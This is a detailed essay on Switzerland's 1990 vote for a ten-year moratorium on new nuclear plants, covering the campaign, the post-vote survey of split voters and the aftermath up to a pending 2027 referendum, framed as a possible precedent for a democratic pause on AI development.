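# The 1990 Swiss nuclear moratorium as a precedent for a democratic AI pause

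## The two initiatives of 1990 and how the vote worked

On 23 September 1990, Swiss voters added a ten-year ban on licences for new nuclear power plants to their federal constitution, against the advice of the government and parliament. On the same day they rejected a second proposal, which would also have closed the existing plants. The case is relevant to the debate about an AI pause (a halt to developing more capable AI systems for a set time or until set conditions are met) because the voters themselves chose to stop building a technology for a fixed period.

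### From signatures to constitutional text

Both proposals were popular initiatives, a Swiss procedure by which citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment if they gather 100,000 valid signatures within a limited period. One earlier attempt to end nuclear power in Switzerland never came to a vote because its sponsors had too few signatures when their time ran out in December 1981. Sponsors may submit either a general suggestion or a finished draft. Both 1990 initiatives were finished drafts, so a yes vote would have put the sponsors' own words into the constitution.

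After an initiative is filed, the Federal Council (Bundesrat), a cabinet of seven, examines the text and sends parliament a message with its advice. The council's *Botschaft über die Volksinitiativen «Stopp dem Atomkraftwerkbau (Moratorium)»* (1989) gives the dates for this case. The sponsors of the moratorium initiative, "Stop the construction of nuclear power plants", filed it on 23 April 1987 with 135,321 valid signatures. The sponsors of the phase-out initiative filed theirs on 1 October with 105,812. The council had two years to answer the moratorium initiative and did so ten days before the deadline, while parliament had until April 1991.

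An initiative must also keep to one subject and not be plainly impossible to carry out. The phase-out text came closer to breaking the single-subject rule, since it combined a ban on nuclear power with new duties on electricity supply. Sponsors of a similar package in 1981 had split it into two initiatives, which let voters accept one without the other. The Federal Council decided that the parts of the phase-out text were related closely enough. Parliament then recommends a yes or a no and may add a counter-proposal, though it offered none in 1990.

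Finally, the amendment needs a double majority, which means a majority of all votes and a majority of the cantons. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes, and an initiative needs twelve. The popular result in each canton decides its vote. In 1990, Uri, with 23,752 eligible voters, had one vote, the same as Zurich with 746,575. An amendment that wins both majorities becomes part of the constitution, and parliament cannot veto it.

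### Two defeats and a reactor accident

The first Swiss nuclear plants met almost no resistance. That changed in 1975, when opponents occupied the building site of a planned plant at Kaiseraugst. A year later they filed an initiative that would have let voters in the affected area refuse a new plant and moved the licensing decision to parliament. On 18 February 1979 voters rejected it by 965,927 to 920,480, with 14 cantons against and 9 in favour. According to a Reuters report in The Press, *Swiss poll rejects N-power curbs* (1979), the government had warned of energy shortages and unemployment, and the revolution in Iran had helped its case by driving up the price of heating oil.

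Three months later voters accepted a stricter licensing law by a large margin. It required proof that a new plant was needed and introduced the general licence, a political decision that comes before the construction licence. The next initiative went further than the one in 1979. It would have banned new plants after Leibstadt, which was then under construction, and the replacement of old ones. It lost on 23 September 1984 by 931,245 votes to 762,792 and carried only 6 cantons.

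On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. Opponents of nuclear power, still shaken by the accident, launched both of the later initiatives that same year (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*). The phase-out initiative came from the Social Democrats and their allies. The moratorium initiative came from an action committee in north-western Switzerland, backed by some 200 organisations, and was first aimed at the planned plant at Kaiseraugst. When that project was abandoned, the committee continued with the initiative because there were still plans for plants at Graben and Verbois.

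### The two texts

Parliament (the Assemblée fédérale) printed the wording of each initiative in a decree of 23 March 1990. The moratorium text is in *Arrêté fédéral relatif à l'initiative populaire Halte à la construction de centrales* (1990), and the phase-out text is in *Arrêté fédéral relatif à l'initiative populaire pour un abandon progressif de l'énergie* (1990).

| | Moratorium initiative | Phase-out initiative |
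|---|---|---|
| Place in the constitution | Transitional provisions, new article 19 | Article 24quinquies, new paragraphs 3 to 5 |
| New plants | No licences for ten years | No further plant may start operating, with no end date |
| Existing plants | No provision | No renewal, and closure as soon as possible |
| Nuclear fuel processing | No provision | No processing plant may start operating |
| Electricity supply | No provision | Duties to save power and generate it cleanly; no new power stations that harm natural waters or protected landscapes; federal support for small decentralised plants |

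The moratorium clause is two sentences long. The first bars four kinds of federal licence for new installations: general, construction, commissioning and operating. A developer who already held one of these licences therefore could not obtain the next. The ban covered both power plants and reactors for heating.

Under the second sentence, an installation counted as new if it had no federal construction licence by 30 September 1986. That date was nearly seven months before the filing and four years before the vote, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by rushing a licence through during the campaign. The definition excluded all five operating plants but covered Kaiseraugst, Graben and Verbois, which had site permits but no construction licence. The Bundesrat put the combined capacity of these three projects at 3,000 megawatts, slightly more than the 2,950 megawatts of all the plants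 then running.

The clause allowed existing plants to keep operating and did not ban nuclear research or imports of nuclear electricity from France. The ban lasted ten years from the day of acceptance and then expired automatically, with no vote or test required. The text did not require anyone to do anything during those ten years.

### Who stood where

The Federal Council opposed both initiatives. It conceded that the moratorium seemed to differ little from the existing situation, since nobody was building plants. But it argued that a ban in the constitution would still do more harm, because it would delay planning, hamper research and make it hard to recruit specialists.

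Parliament opposed both initiatives, the moratorium by narrower margins than the phase-out. In the final votes, the National Council, the larger chamber, opposed the moratorium by 85 to 59 and the phase-out by 89 to 52. The Council of States, which represents the cantons, opposed them by 33 to 7 and 39 to 5 (Caretti 2025, in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). In earlier roll-call votes, taken on the same afternoon, eleven National Councillors backed the moratorium but opposed the phase-out (Nationalrat, *Atomenergie. Volksinitiativen*, 1990).

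Outside parliament, parties and interest groups split mostly along left-right lines. The Social Democrats, the Greens, the Alliance of Independents, the trade unions and the environmental organisations recommended voting yes on both initiatives. So did the small nationalist Swiss Democrats. The Free Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Swiss People's Party and the business and farmers' associations recommended voting no on both, though a few of their cantonal sections disagreed. The Evangelical People's Party recommended voting for the pause and against the exit.

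### The campaign

The opponents' main argument was that nuclear plants supplied 40 percent of Swiss electricity. In its closing appeal, the Schweizerisches Aktionskomitee gegen die beiden Atom-Initiativen (1990), the cross-party committee for a double no, insisted that savings and alternative sources could not replace that much power. Strahm, Brunner and Flüeler (1990) responded in *Faktenordner*, a folder of arguments for the yes side, with a list of savings and substitutes that came to 80 percent, from better appliances to lower exports. The phase-out committee thought Switzerland could replace all its nuclear power by 2030, according to Swissvotes, the database of federal votes that also holds these campaign papers. The Federal Council called this a "dangerous illusion". Much of this dispute was irrelevant to the moratorium, which did not require any plant to shut down, but the opponents'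 appeal told voters that both initiatives aimed to close the plants.

The supply argument that did apply to the moratorium was about growing demand. Electricity use was rising by 2 to 3 percent a year. The *Fiche d'information* (1990) of the Comité romand contre les initiatives "court-circuit" argued that a ten-year moratorium would mean a twenty-year delay, because a new plant would take another ten years to build. In the meantime, Switzerland would buy more power from French reactors over whose safety it had no say. Strahm and colleagues replied that the country had exported far more electricity than it imported throughout the 1980s. They admitted that it had been a net importer in the winter of 1989/90, but blamed utilities that held back reservoir water for profitable sales abroad.

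Opponents of the initiatives argued that nuclear plants emit no carbon dioxide, a point that had played little part in 1979 or 1984. The yes side cited scenarios by a federal expert group, which projected 9 percent more carbon dioxide by 2025 on the nuclear path and 11 percent less under a phase-out. Peter Aliesch, a Free Democratic National Councillor, replied in a press paper sent out with the Aktionskomitee's *Einladung zu einer Fahrt durch Bern im Tram mit dem "Wagon-Restaurant"* (1990), an invitation to a press conference on a tram. He wrote that the experts had assumed strict energy saving only in the phase-out scenario, so the lower emissions came from the saving and were not evidence against reactors. His objection is fair, and it weakens the scenarios as an argument for either initiative.

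The yes side's strongest arguments were about safety and waste. About 905,000 people lived within 30 kilometres of the Beznau reactors, the radius that the Soviet authorities had evacuated around Chernobyl. The national waste cooperative had spent 348 million francs by the end of 1988 without finding a final repository. The government answered that the design of Swiss reactors ruled out a Chernobyl-type explosion, and that the waste needed a repository whether or not the plants closed. The Aktionskomitee added that if nuclear power really was so dangerous, a ten-year halt to new plants made no sense, since it did nothing about the old ones.

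Opponents argued that the moratorium would lead to a phase-out. Adolf Ogi, the Federal Councillor responsible for energy, told the National Council that it was "the entry into the exit". He said the phase-out would be a leap into the unknown and the moratorium would be the run-up. Once the pause was in the constitution, he argued, hardly any young people would train for nuclear work and nobody would believe in a return to nuclear power. Another opponent cited a reader's letter that gave the initiative the first name "Moratorium" and the surname "Phase-out".

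The sponsors, however, accepted before parliament's energy committee that a moratorium is not an energy policy in itself, according to the committee's rapporteur in the Parlamentsdienste's *Atomenergie. Volksinitiativen* (1990). They wanted ten years of serious effort on efficiency and substitutes. If that effort met insurmountable obstacles, and not merely a lack of will, the expiry of the ban would allow a return to nuclear power.

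The wording supports the sponsors, because the ban ended automatically and did not prejudge what came next. But some on their side campaigned differently. An early press service of the Schweizerisches Aktionskomitee gegen die beiden Atom-Initiativen (1990) quoted a leaflet that urged two yeses because the success of even one initiative would politically finish off the "nuclear option". The quotation comes from an opponent, but it fits the yes side's own folder, which argued that keeping the option open could only mean building Graben. Ogi's worry applied whatever the campaigners intended, because a return to nuclear power could remain legal but become impractical if the engineers had left.

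Some critics objected to the very idea of a timed pause. In its last press service, the committee called the sponsors' "pause for thought" a "dangerous pause from thinking", and cited Austria and Italy, which had given up nuclear power and then burned more fossil fuel or imported more electricity. Anton Keller, a Christian Democrat, noted in the tram papers that "moratorium" had until recently meant a delay in paying a debt. He granted that waiting can prevent rash decisions, but feared that problems would pile up in the meantime. The committee's rapporteur complained that ten years was a long time for a country to go without something, but a short time in which to judge energy savings that take hold slowly.

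His colleague Basler, who also spoke for the committee majority, described an alternative that was never put to voters. Basler said that anyone who thought reactors needed improving should demand a moratorium that depended on conditions rather than a fixed period. It would bar new plants until inherently safe reactors existed, or until the disposal of spent fuel was technically, legally and financially secure.

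### The result

The Bundesrat (1991) published the final count in the Federal Gazette.

| | Yes | No | Share of yes | Cantons in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium initiative | 946,077 | 789,209 | 54.5% | 19½ of 23 |
| Phase-out initiative | 816,289 | 915,739 | 47.1% | 7 of 23 |

Turnout was 40.4 percent, so the yes votes for the moratorium came from a little over a fifth of the electorate. Some publications give provisional figures, with a slightly higher yes share of 54.6 percent and a lower turnout of 39.2 percent. These appear, for instance, on the title page of the post-vote survey by Buri and Schloeth (1991), *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 23. September 1990*.

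The moratorium received 129,788 more yes votes than the phase-out, which won it another twelve and a half cantonal votes, including those of Zurich and Bern. Only Aargau, Thurgau, Valais and the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden rejected the moratorium. Aargau, home of the Beznau reactors, voted against it by 74,801 to 48,149, while Basel-Stadt, the city close to Kaiseraugst, accepted it with 71 percent. On the same day, every canton approved a new constitutional article on energy, which the government and parliament had supported. The Federal Council dismissed appeals from Zurich, Bern, Fribourg and Basel-Stadt and confirmed the results on 30 January 1991, four months into the ten-year moratorium.

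## What the post-vote survey says about why the pause passed

The moratorium could not have passed without the support of voters who rejected the phase-out on the same day. There must have been at least about 130,000 of them. Researchers needed a survey to find out who these voters were and what they wanted.

The post-vote survey, called VOX, polls a representative sample after each national vote in Switzerland. The GfS institute in Zurich ran the interviews, and Buri and Schloeth wrote the analysis for the University of Zurich.

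### The sample and its errors

Between 24 September and 18 October 1990, interviewers questioned 959 eligible voters aged 20 to 84, chosen partly at random and partly by quota. This was fewer than planned, so the institute duplicated some interviews to bring the total to 1,005. (Buri and Schloeth report a shortfall of 40, but the two totals differ by 46.) Buri and Schloeth give a margin of error of 3 points, which assumes a purely random sample. The margin for results about voters is at least 4 points, because duplicates add no information and only 549 respondents reported a yes or a no on both initiatives.

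Of those 549, 266 said they had voted yes twice and 191 no twice. Another 83 were split voters, who said yes to the moratorium and no to the phase-out, and 9 reported the reverse. So 64 percent of the sample reported voting for the moratorium and 50 percent for the phase-out, a gap of 13.5 points, compared with 7.4 points in the official results. Split voters make up 15 percent of the sample, but if the reverse combination was as rare at the ballot box as in the survey, their true share was about 9 percent.

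Most of the error comes from the moratorium. Before the institute weighted the data, 68 percent of voters in the sample said they had voted for it, and after weighting the figure was still 9 points too high. *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?* (Funk 2013) compared VOX surveys with the official results of 184 Swiss votes and found an average error of 4.7 points. The moratorium's error was about twice that. The error for the phase-out was 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

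Funk also found that surveys overstate support for proposals that won. The error was about 5 points higher for accepted proposals than for rejected ones, and about 6 points higher where the yes share was between 45 and 55 percent, as it was for both initiatives in 1990. Misreported votes seem to be part of the reason, since respondents were more likely to report a yes against their own party's advice if the proposal had passed. When surveyed in 1990, 728 of the 1,005 respondents correctly said that the moratorium had passed, according to FORS's *Voxit* (2019), an archive of the VOX data.

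So some of the 83 split voters had probably voted no twice and then claimed to have backed the moratorium because it had won. That may not be the whole explanation, because in 2003, when voters rejected both a new moratorium and a new phase-out, the VOX survey again overstated support for the moratorium more than for the phase-out, by 5.7 points against 2.8. Perhaps some people find a moderate position easier to admit to, whether or not it won.

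### Who the split voters were

Buri and Schloeth describe the split voters, in simplified terms, as younger men of the centre-right with no party allegiance. They were more likely than other voters to be male and under 40, and less likely to be poorly educated. Few placed themselves on the left, and none supported the Greens.

The survey's other figures fit the political part of this portrait. Among respondents who placed themselves on the right, 43 percent voted for the moratorium and 24 percent for the phase-out. Among those without a party, the shares were 67 and 50 percent. Green supporters backed both almost equally, at 91 and 90 percent.

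The part about age and sex is less certain. The gap between the two yes shares was 15 points among men and 13 among women, and it was widest, at 23 points, among people in their fifties. In a group of 83, a few interviews can shift the result noticeably. Results for small groups can also be badly wrong. For example, 88 percent of Italian-speaking respondents said they had voted for the moratorium, but the official yes share in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, was 58 percent.

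Unlike the survey, the cantonal results do not depend on voters' memories. The moratorium ran about 8 points ahead of the phase-out in Zurich and Bern, but only 3 to 4 points ahead in Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva (Conseil fédéral 1991). Voting for the moratorium but against the phase-out was therefore more common in the large German-speaking cantons than in these French-speaking ones, where the phase-out won a majority.

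Voters had not always separated related proposals in this way. In 1984 they voted on an initiative against new nuclear plants and another on energy policy, and the yes shares differed by only 0.8 percentage points, although the two proposals were quite different. Buri and Schloeth think the moratorium passed because environmental concern had grown among supporters of the centre-right parties, and because people without a party had become more critical of nuclear power. Supporters of the Swiss People's Party had clearly rejected both initiatives in 1984, but in 1990, 44 percent of them reported voting for the moratorium, against their party's advice.

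### What voters thought the initiatives meant

About four in five respondents could say something about the content of each initiative. Most of them understood the moratorium. Of those who described it, 47 percent mentioned a ten-year stop to building and planning nuclear plants, 20 percent a stop until 2000, and 18 percent simply a stop to new plants. Only 6 percent thought it meant giving up nuclear power, and 4 percent thought it would halt the building of houses and roads.

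Voters understood the phase-out less well. Of those who could describe it, 37 percent expected an immediate end to nuclear power. The text set no date, and only 6 percent mentioned 2030, the year the sponsors had in mind.

Buri and Schloeth suspect that this misunderstanding lost votes for the phase-out. They point out that 45 percent of split voters thought Switzerland could give up nuclear power within 20 to 25 years but still voted against the phase-out. They argue that the sponsors could have won over some of these voters by putting a date in the text. This is plausible, but they do not report how many split voters expected an immediate shutdown, and split voters had other reasons to vote no. If they are right, the moratorium benefited from being on the same ballot as a proposal that seemed more drastic than it was.

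Some people who voted yes did not know they were going against the government. About a quarter of voters did not know what the government and parliament had recommended, and the recommendation on the moratorium caused the most confusion.

### The reasons voters gave

Interviewers asked voters for their reasons in an open question and recorded up to two answers. Among people who voted for the moratorium, 23 percent said it gave the country ten years to research alternative energy, and 22 percent wanted more such research without mentioning the ten years. Another 21 percent said nuclear plants were dangerous, 12 percent named the unsolved waste problem, and 7 percent wanted to use the ten years to make the plants safer. Only 4 percent gave the tactical reason that the moratorium was better than nothing if the phase-out failed.

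Yes voters on the phase-out gave different reasons, with 53 percent naming danger, 30 percent waste and only 15 percent research. Yet they were largely the same people, since three out of four who reported voting for the moratorium also reported voting for the phase-out. They seem to have seen the moratorium as a way to gain time, and not only as a weaker protest against reactors.

Chernobyl came up in only 2 percent of the answers on the moratorium and 7 percent of those on the phase-out. The accident may still have been why people thought of nuclear plants as dangerous in the first place. But alarm was lower when the moratorium passed than it had been just after the accident. In 1986, 61 percent of respondents in another survey called the risks of nuclear power unacceptable, and by 1990 the figure was 54 percent.

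Among those who voted against the moratorium, 29 percent said Switzerland had too little electricity and 17 percent saw no alternative to nuclear power. Few cited the warnings specific to a pause. Only 5 percent said the moratorium would bring a partial phase-out, and 3 percent said Switzerland would lose its specialists to other countries. Almost half gave reasons too varied for Buri and Schloeth to group.

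Voters gave all of these reasons after the vote, and some may be justifications for a choice they had made long before. Nearly half of voters said they had always known how they would vote on the moratorium, and another 17 percent had decided several weeks ahead. The campaign can have persuaded only a minority, but the result was close enough that a minority could decide it.

### Did voters believe it was a phase-out in disguise?

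The survey also allows a test of the opponents' claim that the moratorium would lead to a phase-out. Interviewers read out arguments from the campaign, and the table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed with each.

| Argument | Yes to both | Split voters | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moratorium is a first step to a phase-out | 85 | 57 | 55 |
| The moratorium restricts Switzerland's options in energy policy | 30 | 31 | 68 |
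| A ten-year stop makes it harder to keep up with nuclear progress abroad | 22 | 31 | 67 |
| A phase-out would make Switzerland more dependent on other countries | 20 | 67 | 90 |
| Switzerland will still need nuclear power as demand grows | 14 | 60 | 88 |
| The economic effects of a phase-out would be unbearable | 12 | 52 | 77 |
| Nuclear power is too dangerous at present and a pause for thought is needed | 93 | 64 | 31 |

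Split voters were as likely as the initiatives' opponents to believe that the moratorium was a first step to a phase-out, but they voted for it anyway. They differed from the opponents over the drawbacks of the pause itself. Fifty-nine percent denied that it restricted the country's options, and 64 percent denied that it would cut Switzerland off from progress abroad. Buri and Schloeth conclude that most split voters thought they had nothing to lose from a moratorium but found giving up nuclear power for good too risky.

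This suggests that the slippery-slope warning failed even among people who accepted its premise. A "first step" can be slow, and people who take it may still expect a say on the next one. The people most convinced that the moratorium would lead to a phase-out wanted one, so for them the warning was a reason to vote yes.

For a group of 83, the sampling margin of error is about 11 points, so the 57 percent may not be a real majority. If some of the reported split voters had actually voted no twice, their answers also pulled the middle column towards the right-hand one. The real split voters would then have expected even less harm from the moratorium than the table suggests, and been less convinced that Switzerland needed nuclear power. The finding that they expected little harm from a pause is therefore more reliable than the finding that they were attached to nuclear power.

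### A pause for thought or a lasting stop

Buri and Schloeth write in their summary that a main motive of yes voters was the wish for a ten-year pause for thought. Menzi says the same in a handbook of Swiss votes, but bases this on a post-vote survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

Other answers in the survey fit this reading less well. Asked about nuclear plants in general, 62 percent of split voters said Switzerland should build no more, and another 10 percent also wanted to close the existing ones. Only 24 percent would accept even one more plant. Fifty-five percent said they would resist a plant planned near their home after the ten-year moratorium ended. Many split voters apparently wanted to keep the old plants and never build another, and the moratorium was the closest option on the ballot.

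Even among those who voted for both the moratorium and the phase-out, only 51 percent chose closing all plants as their preferred policy, while 42 percent merely wanted no new ones. Among all respondents, 67 percent opposed new plants but only 26 percent wanted to close the existing ones as well. Given how far the survey overstated the yes vote, actual opposition to new plants may have been lower. Still, the moratorium was much closer to what most people wanted than the phase-out was. It did not pass because its opponents stayed at home, since 78 percent of non-voters said they would have supported it, though they too were answering after it had won.

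Caretti, in a chronicle of Swiss politics, puts more weight on a slow change in values. Young people voted for the phase-out in large numbers, and Caretti sees this and the success of the energy article as possible signs of a shift towards post-materialist values, which rank things like the environment and self-expression above economic security. In the survey, 85 percent of people with purely post-materialist values supported the moratorium, compared with 36 percent of those with purely materialist ones. But 74 percent of the post-materialists also supported the phase-out, so their growing numbers would have helped both initiatives. Only the moratorium passed because split voters supported it and rejected the phase-out, and most of these voters held a mixture of the two sets of values.

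Caretti also suggests a local cause, test drilling by the national waste cooperative. Uri and Vaud had not supported the 1984 initiative, but after the drilling there, both accepted the phase-out in 1990, Uri by a majority of 87 votes.

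## What the moratorium changed, from 1990 to the present dispute

Nobody has started building a nuclear power plant in Switzerland since the 1990 vote. None was under construction just before the vote either, so the moratorium made a difference only if some company would otherwise have built one.

### The projects the ban applied to

Kaiseraugst, one of the three planned plants that the moratorium covered, had already been abandoned. In March 1989 parliament approved a deal that ended the project and paid its promoters 350 million francs. The Council of States approved it unanimously and the National Council by 107 votes to 30. According to the chronicle of Swiss politics by Caretti and others, supporters feared that any delay would raise the price, and they wanted to end a dispute that was blocking the rest of energy policy. One failed motion would have paid the company a symbolic one franc.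 Anti-nuclear groups could have tried to force a referendum on the payment but decided not to.

The Graben project had not been formally abandoned. The company behind it had held a site permit since 1972 and had applied for a general licence in 1979, but the Federal Council never decided on the application. By August 1990 the company was claiming 300 million francs in the Federal Court, arguing that a wait of more than ten years amounted to a refusal. The Federal Council replied that it was willing to continue the procedure and therefore owed nothing.

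In 1994 the court ruled unanimously that the company deserved fair compensation, although Graben, unlike Kaiseraugst, had never received a general licence. It left the two sides to agree on the sum. They settled on 225 million francs, but in July 1995 parliament's finance delegation refused to release the money under an urgent procedure. In early 1996 the two sides agreed on 227 million.

The federal government agreed to pay a total of 577 million francs for two nuclear plants that were never built. It would probably have paid even without the moratorium, because the Kaiseraugst deal came before the vote and the Graben claim was based on a delay that began in 1979.

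Popular initiatives may have contributed to that delay. *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse* (Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sponsors of the initiative that voters rejected in 1984 believed that merely filing it, in 1981, amounted to a moratorium on Kaiseraugst and Graben, because a yes vote would have cancelled any general licence granted in the meantime. The sponsors' belief does not prove what the Federal Council was thinking, but it suggests how the prospect of a vote could hold up a project long before any ban.

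The third project, Verbois, had no construction licence either, and some members of parliament had wanted to abandon it along with the other two in 1989. So no plant was ready to build in September 1990. Even a quick start would have produced no electricity before about 2000, based on the opponents' own estimate of the building time. The industry lost at most ten years of planning because of the ban.

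### Longer lives and more power for the old plants

On 9 November 1990, less than seven weeks after the vote, the Bernese utility BKW applied for a licence with no time limit for its existing Mühleberg plant. It also wanted to raise the reactor's power by 10 percent. A German institute had questioned the plant's safety, and in February 1992, 51.4 percent of voters in the canton of Bern opposed the request in a consultative vote. That December, the Federal Council approved the extra power anyway, but limited the licence to ten years. In 1998 it extended the licence to 2012.

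About ten residents took the case to Strasbourg, because Swiss law gave them no independent court in which to challenge the licence. The European Commission of Human Rights agreed, but in 1997 the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint by twelve votes to eight.

The other owners were also largely successful. Beznau II's owner asked for an unlimited licence and, despite some 18,000 objections, received one until the end of 2004. The government let Gösgen's owner raise the plant's power by 3.5 percent. Leibstadt's owner asked for a 15 percent increase, from 3,138 to 3,600 megawatts of heat output. Unusual corrosion in the reactor delayed the decision, but the Federal Council approved the full increase in October 1998.

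Environmental groups complained that the government was getting round the moratorium, but legally it was not, because the ban covered only new installations. The ban also gave owners a reason to keep their old reactors. In 1991 they already hoped to run them for 60 years instead of the planned 40, which Caretti's chronicle attributes partly to the moratorium. The chronicle also notes that ageing and wear caused most incidents at the plants. A measure that many people supported for safety may therefore have helped to keep the oldest reactors in service, including Beznau I, which started up in 1969 and is still running.

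Some of this would have happened anyway. Beznau II's licence was due to expire in 1993 whatever voters decided, and the industry said it had planned the increase at Gösgen since 1985.

### How Switzerland used the ten years

The moratorium clause did not require any of the work on energy saving and substitutes that its sponsors had promised. But on the day the moratorium passed, 71 percent of voters accepted the energy article, which gave the federal government a constitutional basis for promoting efficiency and renewable energy.

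A federal programme called Energie 2000 followed as the official plan for the pause. It aimed to stabilise energy consumption, but also to get 10 percent more power out of the existing nuclear plants. For a while the two camps kept what people called an "energy armistice". It came under strain in 1992, when some organisations announced they would suspend their work in the programme over the Mühleberg decision.

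Much of the research on alternatives came from utilities that wanted to keep their reactors. The Federal Council had told BKW to study what could replace Mühleberg, and the company published six partial reports and a final one between 1994 and 1996. BKW found that a gas-fired plant on the site would emit 540,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It also found that renewable sources would replace only 3 to 10 percent of the lost electricity, and that saving electricity would not remove the need for a replacement. The final report listed four options: gas, a larger hydroelectric plant, imports and a new nuclear plant. At the same time, BKW was applying for an unlimited licence for Mühleberg.

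In a 1997 study for the association of Swiss power companies, Hans Rudolf Gubser, the director of the company that ran Beznau, concluded that Switzerland could technically do without nuclear power from 2030, the phase-out committee's target year. His scenario required about 240,000 small plants supplying both heat and electricity, and a few large gas-fired plants. It would have cost 46 billion francs and significantly increased carbon dioxide emissions. The association quickly played the study down.

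Switzerland carried out few of these ideas. Nuclear plants still supplied 39 percent of the country's electricity in 1997, almost the same share as in 1990. On 24 September 2000, the day after the moratorium expired, voters rejected three proposals for a levy on non-renewable energy. The country also did not find a place for its nuclear waste. Voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected plans for a repository at Wellenberg in 1995 and 2002. In 1999 the Federal Council estimated that storing the waste would cost 13.7 billion francs, of which the operators had set aside 6.25 billion.

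The Swiss Energy Foundation, which had campaigned for the moratorium, said as early as 1995 that it was disappointed with how the authorities had applied it. Its disappointment was reasonable, because the ten years produced studies and a new constitutional article but hardly any replacement for nuclear power.

### From expiry to an open-ended ban

Both camps prepared for the moratorium's end well in advance. In 1995 the Swiss Association for Atomic Energy warned of a possible electricity shortage after 2010 and began a publicity campaign to keep new plants possible. A year later Moritz Leuenberger, Ogi's successor as energy minister, said he personally opposed building new plants. In 1999 anti-nuclear groups filed two initiatives modelled on those of 1990. The table lists the national votes on nuclear plants since then.

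| Vote | Proposal | What a yes meant | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | "Moratorium Plus" initiative | No new plants for ten years, no power increases, and a possible referendum on running any plant beyond 40 years | 41.6% |
| May 2003 | "Electricity without nuclear" initiative | Closure of all five reactors by 2014 | 33.7% |
| November 2016 | Nuclear phase-out initiative | No new plants, and closure of existing ones after 45 years at most | 45.8% |
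| May 2017 | Energy Act | No new plants, but existing ones may run as long as they are safe | 58.2% |
| February 2027 | Amendment to the Nuclear Energy Act | New plants can get licences again | Vote pending |

In May 2003, 955,624 people voted for a moratorium, slightly more than in 1990, although the result looks like a clear change of mind. The number voting against had risen by about 550,000, in a larger electorate and with a turnout of 50 percent.

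Berclaz, Dupraz and Eperon (2025), in *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*, give several reasons for the defeat. The memory of Chernobyl had faded, and the business federation Economiesuisse had budgeted 12 to 15 million francs for advertising. Opponents attacked the two initiatives as if they were one. Unlike in 1990, the sponsors did not win votes beyond the Social Democrats and the Greens, according to the VOX survey.

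The text had also become more demanding. Its sponsors sought to ban power increases and limit the life of old plants, closing the gaps that utilities had used in the 1990s. This made the new moratorium less like a simple pause and may have put off people who wanted to keep the existing plants. The survey found that most respondents, including most no voters, opposed building new plants. Nearly a third of no voters could give no reason for their vote, and Berclaz and colleagues suspect that many did not know what the initiative contained. Even allowing for the survey's bias, the no vote was weak evidence that people wanted more reactors.

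The 2003 phase-out vote is an unfair test of Buri and Schloeth's idea that a date in the text would have won votes in 1990. The 2003 initiative set dates and did much worse, but its deadlines were much earlier than 2030 and would have closed Mühleberg and both Beznau reactors within two years.

Because voters had rejected both initiatives, a new Nuclear Energy Act could take effect in 2005. It allowed new plants but made each general licence subject to an optional referendum, a national vote that 50,000 signatures can force. In 2008 power companies applied for licences to build at Gösgen, Beznau and Mühleberg. In February 2011, 51.2 percent of voters in the canton of Bern supported a new plant at Mühleberg. The canton had narrowly opposed increasing the old plant's output in 1992.

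A month later, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Swiss government suspended the three applications within days, and in May it decided to phase out nuclear power.

Voters then made much the same distinction as in 1990. In November 2016 they refused to close existing plants early, and six months later they accepted a law that banned new ones. The law also increased support for renewable energy, which may be the only reason some people voted for it. The ban took effect in January 2018. BKW shut down Mühleberg in December 2019, although the law did not require it to. That left four reactors, which supplied 27.2 percent of the electricity generated in Switzerland in 2025, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026).

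### The attempt to lift the ban

Unlike the moratorium, the present ban has no end date, but it is easier to repeal. The moratorium was part of the constitution, so lifting it early would have required a double majority. The present ban is an ordinary law, which parliament can change unless opponents force a referendum and win a simple majority of the votes.

The attempt to repeal the ban on new nuclear plants began with a popular initiative called "Electricity for everyone at all times (Stop blackouts)". The Federal Council opposed the initiative because it would change the constitution, but in August 2025 the Council proposed a law that would allow new plants again.

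Parliament nearly postponed the decision on 15 June 2026, when the National Council voted 100 to 97 to send the bill back to the government. ee-news.ch's *Ständerat* (2026) reports that the Council of States refused by 28 to 16 the next day, after its energy committee had ordered a study of the financial consequences, due by the end of the year. Parliament passed the bill on 18 June, again by a narrow margin in the National Council.

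Opponents had until 8 October to collect 50,000 signatures. An alliance that included the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Green Liberals handed in more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The alliance's own statement, *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (Nein zu neuen AKW, 2026), gives 131,793. On 28 October the Federal Council set the vote for 28 February 2027, and the ban remains in force until then. The outcome is hard to predict. In an online poll in September 2024, 53 percent supported lifting the ban, but the poll preceded the campaign and most of the present argument about costs.

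### Did the moratorium cause the halt?

One interpretation of this history is that voters made a reversible decision and later revisited it. A competing interpretation is that the moratorium mostly ratified a halt that protest, cost and accidents had already caused.

The events after 2000 fit the first reading. The ban ended on schedule, voters declined to renew it, and utilities applied to build new plants in 2008. Ogi had warned that nobody would believe in a return to nuclear power after a ten-year ban, but the utilities evidently did. The moratorium also did not lead directly to a phase-out. The government decided on one only after a second major accident, more than ten years after the ban had expired.

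The 1990s fit the second reading better. No project was ready, and even the industry was losing interest. Caretti sees signs of this in the 1997 study and attributes it largely to the opening of the European electricity market, which promised cheaper nuclear power from abroad. New plants in Switzerland would have been expensive and politically contested. If the ban had been holding back a company eager to build, an application should have followed soon after September 2000, but none came for more than seven years.

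That gap is not conclusive, because the two new initiatives were pending until 2003 and the new act did not take effect until 2005. A company that applied in 2001 would have risked the same fate as Graben. Political uncertainty may therefore have discouraged construction even when no ban was in force, and the moratorium's supporters helped prolong that uncertainty.

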